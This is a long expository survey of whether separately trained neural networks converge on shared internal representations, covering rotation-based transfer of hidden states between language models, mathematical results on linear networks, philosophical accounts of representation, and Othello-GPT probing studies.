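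Chaining two rotations, from model A to model B and then to model C, kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. The chain should have lost more if each rotation fitted only the peculiarities of one pair. Rotations using only 256 principal components from each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, so much of what the models share for this task lies in relatively few dimensions.

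In a further test, rotated states led recipients to give the right answer for 18% of their "dark memories", facts that a model stores but fails to recall. EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026) reports 1.1% or less for the controls. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that recall can fail because of a poor key, even when the knowledge is in the weights. Alternatively, the donor's state may already contain some information about the answer, so the recipient would not have to retrieve all of it.

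The experiment covered only facts about a single subject, and the main test used only facts that both models already recalled. It did not test whether a hidden state from the middle of a longer chain of reasoning would transfer, which is where Zhang and Xin's linear map failed. The researchers chose the donor and recipient layers that worked best on a validation set. They measured accuracy on separate test facts, so this choice should not inflate the scores, but the results apply only to the best pair of layers.

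### Other evidence for rotations

Other work in 2026 found that rotations make hidden states usable across models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that separately trained transformers compute the same function in spaces that differ by a random rotation. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's hidden states worse than predicting their average would. For small Pythia models, one rotation raised the reconstruction score to between 0.85 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had transferred sparse autoencoders between language models of different sizes with a linear map and a shift.

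Two language models may agree because they trained on much of the same text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reduces this problem by using models that each learned a single language. The researchers fitted a rotation on translated sentences, then used it to transfer facts such as capitals between models. From English to German, the transferred state moved the prediction in the right direction 85% of the time, compared with 98% for the German model's own state and about 50% for random states. The transferred state therefore achieved roughly three-quarters of the own state's improvement over chance. Identical wording cannot explain this result, although texts in different languages still describe many of the same facts.

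### Trask's claim of validation

Two days after the Stanford results appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask published *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026), in which he wrote that networks "are converging on the same neurons" and that laboratories are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI.

The experiment matched the two models with a rotation, but did not find the same neurons in both. A rotation generally mixes all the units in a layer, so two models can match after rotation without having any unit in common. If they had the same neurons, reordering the units would be enough to match them. Gurnee and colleagues found that few GPT-2 neurons have close counterparts in separately trained copies.

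The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that agreement between models grows as they become more capable, but Cheng and colleagues' results do not clearly show this. Gemma 2 27B was a less successful donor to Llama 3.1 8B than the smaller Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen2.5 14B was a less successful donor to Qwen2.5 7B than the 1.5B version was. These comparisons are too few to rule out a trend.

Trask also wrote that the same neurons appear even when networks train on images instead of text. The Stanford experiment did not test this, because all 12 of its models were language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares vision and language models and concludes that they agree approximately up to a rotation. However, when it tests whether one model's directions can control another's output, the models being steered are language models.

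Trask suggested that laboratories may be recreating 99.99% of neurons in each new training run, but the experiment did not measure this figure. Its main test excluded facts that only one of the two models recalled, so it could not have estimated how much the models have in common. Trask used the figure to argue that training could become far cheaper and that AI capabilities will probably level off as new concepts run out, which would reduce the risk from self-improving AI systems. These conclusions need separate evidence, because agreement on facts that both models already know does not show how much either has left to learn.

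## Mathematical results on when a task fixes the representation, 1989–2026

Networks can produce the same correct outputs with very different hidden layers, as the copying and rescaled networks at the start showed. Several theorems establish how much the hidden layer can still vary once the training procedure, the data or the size of the weights is also specified. Most of these theorems concern linear networks, whose units only pass on weighted sums, because mathematicians can solve these networks exactly.

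### The linear autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input as its output. If it has fewer hidden units than inputs, it must discard some information. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) described every solution for a linear autoencoder with one hidden layer and squared error. They proved that the error has no local minima apart from the best solution, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most.

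Suppose the inputs are three uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the network has two hidden units. The best network keeps the first two numbers and loses a variance of 1. A network that keeps the first and third loses 4, but this is not a local minimum. Tilting the third direction towards the second by an angle θ raises the variance it captures from 1 to 1 + 3 sin²θ, so even a tiny tilt reduces the error. The general proof likewise shows that the network keeps some set of principal components wherever the error surface is flat, and that if a leading one is missing, a small tilt towards it reduces the error.

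The optimum determines which subspace the network keeps, but not the axes within it. The hidden units in the example could hold the first two inputs, their sum and difference, or a stretched version of either. The hidden representations of two optimal autoencoders therefore differ by at most an invertible linear map.

The theorem describes the error surface, not the path training takes across it. In a companion paper, Baldi warned that saddle points, where the surface is flat but not at a minimum, could slow gradient descent. Those with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proved that linear networks of any depth have no poor local minima, but that networks with more than three layers have saddle points where the curvature does not indicate a direction of descent.

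### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, calculated how a linear network with one hidden layer changes as it learns the properties of a set of items. They assumed a small learning rate, small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. The inputs therefore give no information about which items are alike, as in Hinton's family trees.

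Their method splits the training data into modes. Each mode links a distinction among the items to the properties that go with it, and has a strength s that measures how much of the data it explains. The network learns each mode separately. If a is the strength the network has learned so far, a₀ its value at the start and τ a constant that sets the speed of learning, then at time t

a = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

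This S-shaped curve arises because a mode passes through two layers. Its learned strength, a, is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, each about √a. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a, so a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. Growth is slow while a is tiny, then rapid, then slow again as a approaches s. The same researchers had already found such long plateaus and sudden improvements in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013).

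A version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, the animals can move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The table gives the modes, with a₀ = 0.001:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s | Time to reach half strength |
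|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 3.5τ |

The squares of the strengths are 7, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to the 12 facts in the data. The distinction between animals and plants explains three times as much as the one between birds and fish, so the network learns it sooner. At time 2.5τ, the hidden states for the canary and the oak are 1.21 apart, while those for the canary and the salmon are 0.51 apart. By the end of training, these distances have grown to 1.65 and 1.41.

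Learning in this order also causes temporary mistakes. At 2.5τ the network's output for "the salmon can fly" is about 0.38, although the target is always 0. The network has learned that the salmon resembles the canary but has hardly begun to learn their differences. Saxe and colleagues compared such errors to young children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. A linear network without a hidden layer learns all its modes at about the same speed and never makes these mistakes.

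The theory also gives a condition for learning a category at all. Suppose K items tend to share L features, in a noisy set of N items and M features. The network detects the category only if

R × KL / √(NM) > 1

where R measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. With R = 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features scores 1.26, so the network learns it. In this setting, training for correct outputs does produce meaningful internal structure, provided the structure is strong enough in the data.

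### The role of small starting weights

Small starting weights fix the geometry. When training takes very small steps, the difference between the squares of a hidden unit's outgoing and incoming weights stays constant. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and their product must be 1. If they start at 0.01 and 0.02, both end at about 1. If the incoming weight starts at 3 and the outgoing weight at 0, they end at about 3.02 and 0.33, and the hidden activity is about three times as large as in the first case for the same output.

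With several hidden units, small starting weights likewise rule out almost all stretching. Networks trained on the same data then have hidden states that differ only by a rotation, so the distance between any two inputs' hidden states is the same in every network. Saxe and colleagues suggested that this could explain why patterns of neural similarity are alike across people, and even between people and monkeys.

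The proof does not cover nonlinear networks, but in an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network learned about plants and animals in the same order, from broad distinctions to fine ones.

### Which constraints tie representation to function

Braun and colleagues studied all the solutions of a two-layer linear network, regardless of how training might reach them. They asked what practical advantages would favour solutions in which the training data determine the similarities among hidden states.

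Robustness to noisy inputs is not enough. Noise in the input passes through the whole network, so its effect depends only on the overall function, and the copying and rescaled networks suffer equally. Noise in the weights is different. An error in an outgoing weight is multiplied by the hidden activity, and an error in an incoming weight is multiplied by the outgoing weight. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

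(total squared hidden activity) + (total squared outgoing weights)

Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the smallest sum of squared activities and outgoing weights all have the same similarities among their hidden states, and so differ only by a rotation or reflection. For example, a unit whose activity and outgoing weight are both 1 adds 2 to the sum, while a unit with values of 10 and 0.1 adds 100.01, although the product is 1 in both cases.

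Choosing the smallest weights also fixes the similarities, but generally at different values than the other constraint does. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each satisfy a sensible constraint, and still have different similarities. The two constraints give the same similarities if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Eight ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Rescaling hidden units, duplicating them or adding useless ones left the outputs unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Duplication did the least harm because the noise partly averaged out. Robustness to this noise is one reason separate systems might converge, but the results don't show whether ordinary training selects for it.

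### Three proposed causes of convergence

Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why large networks might converge. One is that networks now learn many tasks at once, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They noted that predicting text can be seen as a large collection of tasks. Their main evidence is the correlation between competence and agreement among their 78 vision models.

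Another proposed cause of convergence is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. The evidence cited for this includes findings that similarity between networks increases with the size of models and datasets. Some of that evidence is now weaker, because wide layers can raise similarity scores by chance.

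Their third suggestion is that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly so. Weight decay encourages simplicity directly, but networks seem to have this bias even without it. For example, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) cites work showing that depth biases linear networks towards mappings that use few independent directions. But a bias towards simple functions does not determine the hidden layer, which would be much more constrained by a bias towards small weights.

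Huh and colleagues also gave a proof for an idealised contrastive learner, a network that learns to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. At its optimum, the similarity of two observations, up to a constant, is

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, the ratio is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.1) = 4 and the similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so both networks learn the same similarities. As a partial check, the researchers arranged colours by how often they occur together, once using images and once using text. Both arrangements roughly matched human colour perception. The proof depends on the training objective and the perfect match between pictures and descriptions, and doesn't use any of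 the three proposed causes.

### Agreement from the noise in training

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found a different cause. They considered two deep linear networks, each placed between its own fixed linear layers. The networks may differ in width and depth, and each receives the same data through a different invertible linear map. They assumed that the noise in the target outputs is independent of the inputs.

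Both networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after small random batches of examples. Earlier work had shown that its finite, noisy steps act approximately like a penalty:

error + η × average squared gradient

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient is the list of rates at which the error on an example changes with each weight. Ziyin and Chuang proved that if both networks minimise this total in the limit of small η, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall change of scale.

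The proof relies on the fact that solutions with the same outputs have different gradients. For example, if a layer's incoming weights are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c, the squared gradient for the incoming weights is divided by c² and the squared gradient for the outgoing weights is multiplied by c². If the squared gradients start at 16 and 1, their sum is 17. At c = 2, the sum falls to 4 + 4 = 8, its minimum. Applying the same argument to every way of mixing the units gives equations in which the fixed layers and the different views of the data cancel out.

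None of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed applies here. The networks learn only one task, extra capacity plays no role, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none computes a simpler one than another. Ziyin and Chuang listed six things that break the agreement between networks, including weight decay, infinitely small training steps and differences in the information the two networks receive.

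Weight decay breaks the agreement because the solution with the smallest weights, and therefore the similarities, depends on how the inputs are encoded. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that the smallest weights fix the similarities, since they compared networks that receive the same inputs.

The theorem's conclusion is also stronger than anything seen in practice. It implies that the middle layers only rotate their input and that most of the computation happens in the first and last layers. In real networks, successive layers usually differ by more than a rotation, which is why Kornblith and colleagues could use CKA to identify corresponding layers.

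### Two views of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun proved a result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026). A JEPA is trained on pairs of inputs, called views, to give both views in a pair similar hidden states. Another term in its objective stops it from giving every input the same state.

The theorem assumes a finite world in which each kind of data, such as images or text, shows every state of the world in its own distinct way. It also assumes that training pairs any two states as often in one kind of data as in another, and that the best solution is unique up to rotation. Under these assumptions, the best image network and the best text network agree up to a rotation. The short proof replaces each image or text with the state it shows, which makes the two training problems identical,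 so they have the same solutions.

The representation is unique only if the distinctions the network keeps are more strongly correlated within training pairs than those it discards. Suppose each pair starts with one of the four living things above. The other member is the same item 60% of the time, the other animal or plant of its own kind 30% of the time, and each of the remaining two 5% of the time. The members of a pair then have a correlation of 0.8 on the distinction between animals and plants, and 0.3 on both finer distinctions. A network with one hidden unit encodes animal or plant. With two, the second unit can encode bird or fish just as well as tree or flower, so separate networks may differ. With three, the network can encode all the distinctions, so separate networks agree again.

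A second theorem bounds the disagreement when the two kinds of data pair states differently. The bound grows with the difference between the pairings and shrinks as the gap widens. In 300 simulated worlds, the actual disagreement never exceeded 18% of the bound.

Balestriero and LeCun distinguished good views, such as two people's captions for one photograph, from bad views, such as two altered copies of one caption. Altered copies share wording as well as subject. If they preserve the wording better than some feature of the scene, the network uses part of its hidden layer to represent wording, which no rotation can match to an image. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a wider class of views that also lead to a single solution up to rotation.

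Next-word prediction has a similar form. The two views are the beginning of a text and its continuation, which share an author's style as well as a subject. The objective also determines the hidden states at best up to an invertible linear map, because the output weights can undo any such map. The researchers acknowledged that their theorem about bad views does not strictly cover language models, and treated poor alignment as a prediction to test.

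The researchers trained text networks with 109 million parameters on descriptions of web images and compared them with the vision model DINOv2. On the Wikipedia test that Huh and colleagues used, the network trained with good views scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples. The network trained on next-word prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million, about 42 times as many. This ratio may be too high, because the researchers did not score the next-word network earlier in training and each good-view sample contained three texts. With a smaller network and 21.6 million samples for each method, good views scored 0.108 and next-word prediction scored 0.071.

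After 900 million samples, the good-view network scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. But an AI model that could see the images wrote two of the three texts for each one, so the comparison with Qwen depends partly on information from images. In a smaller test, replacing these captions with a paraphrase made from text alone lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison between training methods is fairer because they used the same texts, although only the good-view method directly used information about which texts described the same image. In a separate experiment, training a next-word prediction network on pairs of captions for the same image raised its score only from 0.042 to 0.043.

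The experiments did not meet the theorem's assumptions. Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views by the researchers' definition. The results support their advice about training pairs more directly than they support the theorem.

### Hidden states of a process and shared attributes

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied abstract machines called transducers instead of networks. A transducer has hidden states, receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. One example alternates between outputting 0 and 1 when the action is "continue", and pauses when the action is "stay". This requires only two states, and a four-state version can be reduced to two by merging states that behave alike.

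Machines with the same behaviour all reduce to one smallest machine if they are linear, which allows negative "probabilities", or predictive, which means that the last state, action and output determine the next state. This is not true of machines in general. Cifuentes proved that both results still hold approximately when the machines' behaviour differs slightly. For linear machines with finitely many dimensions, the proof uses a table with a row for each possible history and a column for each possible future. The rows span the state space of the smallest machine, so machines with nearly the same behaviour have nearly the same states, up to an invertible linear map.

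The result applies to neural networks only if their hidden layers contain such machines in their smallest form. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained tracked the hidden processes behind their data, which gives this idea some support. But large models may also keep information that the smallest machine would discard.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a model that predicts a weaker kind of agreement. In the model, each item has a few attributes, which are the same for every network. Each network represents an attribute as a direction, and its hidden state for an item is a weighted sum of the directions for that item's attributes, plus some noise. If the directions are nearly at right angles to each other and the noise is small, two items have similar hidden states when they share enough attributes.

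For example, suppose a dog and a cat share the attributes animal, furry and pet, a dog and a wolf share only the first two, and a dog and a car share none. If a network gives every attribute a weight of 1, the similarities are 3, 2 and 0, ignoring any later rescaling. If another gives "pet" a weight of 2, they are 6, 2 and 0. The cat is the dog's nearest neighbour in both networks, but the distances differ. This matches what Gröger and colleagues measured, although the model assumes that all networks use the same attributes and does not explain why they would.

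### Which kind of sameness each result gives

| Result | Main condition | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | Linear autoencoder at its minimum error | Any invertible linear map |
| Saxe and colleagues | Same data, small starting weights | Rotation |
| Braun and colleagues | Same data, smallest weights or greatest robustness to weight noise | Rotation |
| Huh and colleagues | Ideal contrastive learner, exact match between kinds of data | Rotation, apart from a constant added to the similarities |
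| Ziyin and Chuang | Linear networks, noise from stochastic gradient descent | Rotation and overall size |
| Balestriero and LeCun, JEPAs | Same pairing of world states, unique solution | Rotation |
| Balestriero and LeCun, next-word prediction | Ideal solution with a large enough hidden layer | At least any invertible linear map |
| Cifuentes | Smallest linear machine | Any invertible linear map |
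| *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* | Shared attributes, little noise | Distances, though neighbours largely agree |

Every result that fixes the representation up to a rotation assumes more than correct outputs, such as small weights, noisy training or a suitable choice of training pairs. In the Stanford experiment, a rotation was enough to move many facts between language models. Next-word prediction alone would also allow the models' hidden spaces to be stretched relative to each other, so if a rotation captures most of the relationship, something else in training must limit the stretching. Small starting weights and the noise in gradient descent are plausible causes, but the proofs of this effect cover only linear networks.

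## What counts as a representation in a trained network, 2007–2026

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that a hidden unit can carry information that the rest of the network uses without representing anything. He classed most hidden units as receptors, which respond reliably to some condition and pass the effect on. The metal strip in a thermostat does the same when it bends as the room warms and opens a switch. The properties of the metal and the wiring fully explain this process, so saying that the strip represents the temperature adds nothing to the explanation.

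Ramsey did accept maps and models as representations. The parts of a map relate to one another as the places do, so a traveller can work out a route from it. By this standard, the hidden unit in the XOR network of 1985 is a receptor, because it comes on only when both inputs are off and then switches off the output. The parity network is a better candidate, since the order of its five hidden patterns matches the order of the counts. But Ramsey's standard would also require evidence that the network uses that order rather than reacting to each pattern separately.

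*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes Ramsey's later complaint that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

### Behaviour without representations

An older and more radical view is that intelligent behaviour may need no internal representations. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots without a central map. One layer of control steered the robot away from obstacles and another made it wander. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly. Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that it was better to use the world as its own model.

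Tim van Gelder's example, from 1995, was the centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. At a constant spindle speed ω, arms of length l settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = g / (lω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6, so an observer could read the speed from the angle. Van Gelder nevertheless denied that the angle represents the speed. Each continuously affects the other, and the equations for the whole system explain its behaviour without mentioning representations.

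The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the designer connected the valve to the arms to supply the information about speed that the valve needs. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already argued that examples like Brooks's robots were too easy. A robot avoiding a wall can sense the wall the whole time, but a person planning next year's holiday has to deal with something absent. A language model answering a question about France also has to deal with something absent.

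Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines function with structure. Shea asks whether evolution or learning has stabilised a behaviour, and whether information in an internal state helps explain how the system achieves it. The information can come from a correlation, as when a unit activates for vowels, or from a structural match. Place cells in a rat's brain each fire at a particular location, and the links between the cells match the layout of the locations. If the rat uses those links to plan a route, they represent the layout.

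On Shea's account, a trained network's hidden units can have functions, because training kept the weights that reduced the error. Simple detectors can therefore count as representations. Ramsey would call many of them receptors rather than representations, so the two disagree partly about how much calling something a representation should add to a causal explanation.

### Information, use and error

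Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for testing whether a pattern of activity in a network's hidden states represents a property of the input. The pattern should carry information about the property, the network should use that information for its task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property.

Information has a standard measure. If R is the hidden state and z the property, it is

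I = H(z) − H(z given R)

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all sentences have a singular subject, and a hidden unit is on for 90% of those and off for 90% of the rest. Without the unit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the subject. Knowing the unit's activity leaves 0.47 bits, so the unit carries 0.53 bits of information.

Researchers train a probe to predict the property from the hidden state. A powerful probe may perform computations that the network never does, so Yetman recommends small, simple ones. Even a simple probe can detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Yetman describes, trained probes on the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but did much worse on negated versions of the statements, in some cases worse than guessing. They had apparently detected a property that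 only correlated with truth in the original statements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also requires beliefs to be coherent, which would rule out a state that marks both a statement and its negation as true.

Harding proposes testing whether a network uses information by removing it from the hidden state, leaving the rest of the state unchanged, and checking whether performance falls. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult. If erasing whether a subject is singular also removes some information about which word is the subject, performance may fall for that reason instead.

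The third criterion allows for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that the philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so that a state can carry only what is true. A theory based on that notion alone needs a further account of mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the state so that it marks "waltzes" as a noun should then correct the classification. If it does not, the error probably has another cause.

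A thermostat seems to meet all three criteria. Its strip carries information about the room's temperature, the heating system uses that information, and a candle beneath the strip makes it misrepresent that temperature. The criteria therefore do not answer Ramsey's objection. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

Yetman drops the third criterion, arguing that the same map can reliably produce success or failure depending on how someone reads it. A driver who stays on the motorways can also succeed with a map that gets every other road wrong. Yetman instead asks whether the information supports robust behaviour, which survives small changes in circumstances, and whether the state helps cause that behaviour.

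Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, set a stricter requirement that a representational mechanism must evaluate its information, for example by checking whether two sources agree. A typewriter fails this test because it responds to every keystroke but cannot detect a wrong word. An ordinary thermostat would also fail, and so would many hidden units if the rest of the network never checks them. They add that comparing tables of similarities cannot by itself establish that a system has such a mechanism.

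### A board that the network never saw

The most studied test case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on written records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The records listed only the squares played, such as A4 then E6, with no board, colours or rules.

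Yetman reports that 99.99% of the moves the network predicted were legal. The figure was 99.98% when the researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from training and tested the network on the full range. A look-up table of training games could not do this. But different mechanisms can produce the same good behaviour. In Yetman's example, a driver who reaches a school without knowing the route may have a map, or may habitually turn right and happen to arrive there.

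Kenneth Li and colleagues therefore trained probes on the network's internal activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of the squares wrong, but probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a version of the network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read from the activations.

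They then adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the predictions followed the board in the hidden states even when that board did not match the actual game. This is evidence that the hidden states meet all three of Harding's criteria.

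The need for a nonlinear probe left some doubt, because the probe itself might have worked out part of the board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of that doubt in 2023 by relabeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe then classified over 99% of the squares correctly, and adding a single direction to the hidden state could change a disc's owner.

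Converting between the two sets of labels is the exclusive-or problem again. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is moving, or if neither is the case. Even if a hidden state holds both facts in separate directions, no weighted sum of them can give the colour, just as the perceptron could not compute exclusive-or. The first linear probes failed because the researchers described the board differently from the way the network encoded it.

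### Many local rules

A linear reading shows how the hidden state encodes the board, but not how the network computes it. In 2024, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that Othello-GPT seemed to use many local rules, which the group called a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron might respond when a particular square has just been played and its neighbours are in a particular state, and update the encoded owner of a few nearby discs.

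This objection counts more against the idea that the network learned one compact procedure for playing Othello, applied everywhere on the board, than against the claim that it represents the board. If the local rules together produce an encoding of the board that later layers use to choose moves, that encoding can be a representation even though no single procedure produces it. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, also argues against expecting a network to have just one kind of representation.

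The rules matter if they let the network find legal moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network often settled on legal moves late in a game at an earlier layer than the one where the board became fully readable. Most empty squares are legal by then, so the network may only need to know which squares are empty. A network can therefore use its board representation in one part of the game and a shortcut in another.

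Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the test to seven language models in 2025, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen. They reported that all seven learned the board's layout and that their learned features were very similar. The Othello results are therefore also some evidence of convergence, although all the models trained on the same game and had to track the same discs.

### Good predictions without a map

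Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is too easy a test. On a very tall Connect Four board, for example, a program that ignores the game and picks any column will almost always make a legal move, because columns rarely fill up.

They tested whole continuations instead. Two sequences should allow the same continuations if they lead to the same situation, and differ in at least one if they don't. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from the hidden state. But the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's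 directions had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist.

These faults had practical effects. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of the turns, the share of valid journeys from a network trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random walks did much better, probably because its training data included many more ways to reach each intersection. Similarly, an Othello network trained on randomly generated games did well on the new tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Whether an architecture acquires a coherent map can therefore depend on its training data.

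In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested which assumptions a network relies on when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on them. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that best described the transformer's predicted forces did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the sample.

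They applied the same method to Othello networks. After further training on a few examples, the networks tended to give similar answers for boards with the same legal next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently. The original training had rewarded them only for predicting legal moves. This result is consistent with the earlier interventions, because a network's hidden states can contain a usable representation of the board even if the network groups boards more coarsely, by their legal next moves, when it learns a new task.

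Whether a transformer learns the law also depends on the constraints its designers add. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the past positions in the input. These networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When attention was limited to the most recent positions, the hidden states encoded the Newtonian force instead. Both solutions allowed accurate prediction. A network can fit the curve of the whole orbit if it has a long history of positions, but it needs the force if it has only the last few.

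### Simple features take up more room

Even when a network computes two features equally well, one may be much easier to find in its hidden states. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to report several independent features of their inputs, some simple and some complex. The networks learned both kinds equally well, and both mattered equally to the output, but the simple features accounted for much more of the variation in the hidden states. Features that the networks learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variation.

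Suppose, for example, that nine of a layer's ten units each copy a simple feature and the tenth holds a complex one, and that both features take values of 1 or −1. One output averages the nine copies and another reads the tenth unit, so both features have equal effects on the outputs. But the simple feature accounts for 90% of the variation in the layer. Two inputs that differ only in the simple feature are 6 apart, while two that differ only in the complex one are 2 apart.

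This bias affects most of the methods used since NETtalk. Cluster trees, principal components and similarity scores all give more weight to features with more variation. High agreement between networks may therefore come mostly from simple features they share, while they differ on complex ones. In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues gave homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It allows a computer to calculate with data that remain encrypted, so the internal states look like noise but contain all the information needed for the calculation.

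### Are networks "already clean"?

Two statements from late 2026 differ on how far researchers can get by studying a network's parts. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the parts are already understandable. The essay concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

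The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each neuron then takes part in many unrelated features, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate them. Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, now thinks it was misread. The evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, but no later neuron uses that combination. Improving the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

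Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows by related steps. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of cases had one main job, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. They also depend on how much weak activity the researchers include.

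In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model more systematically. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers, where only some groups of neurons run for each token, raised the prediction error by 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, so a rough description could do well. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' activity token by token, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons.

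In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 12% including neurons that are always available, compared with their figure of 7.8%.

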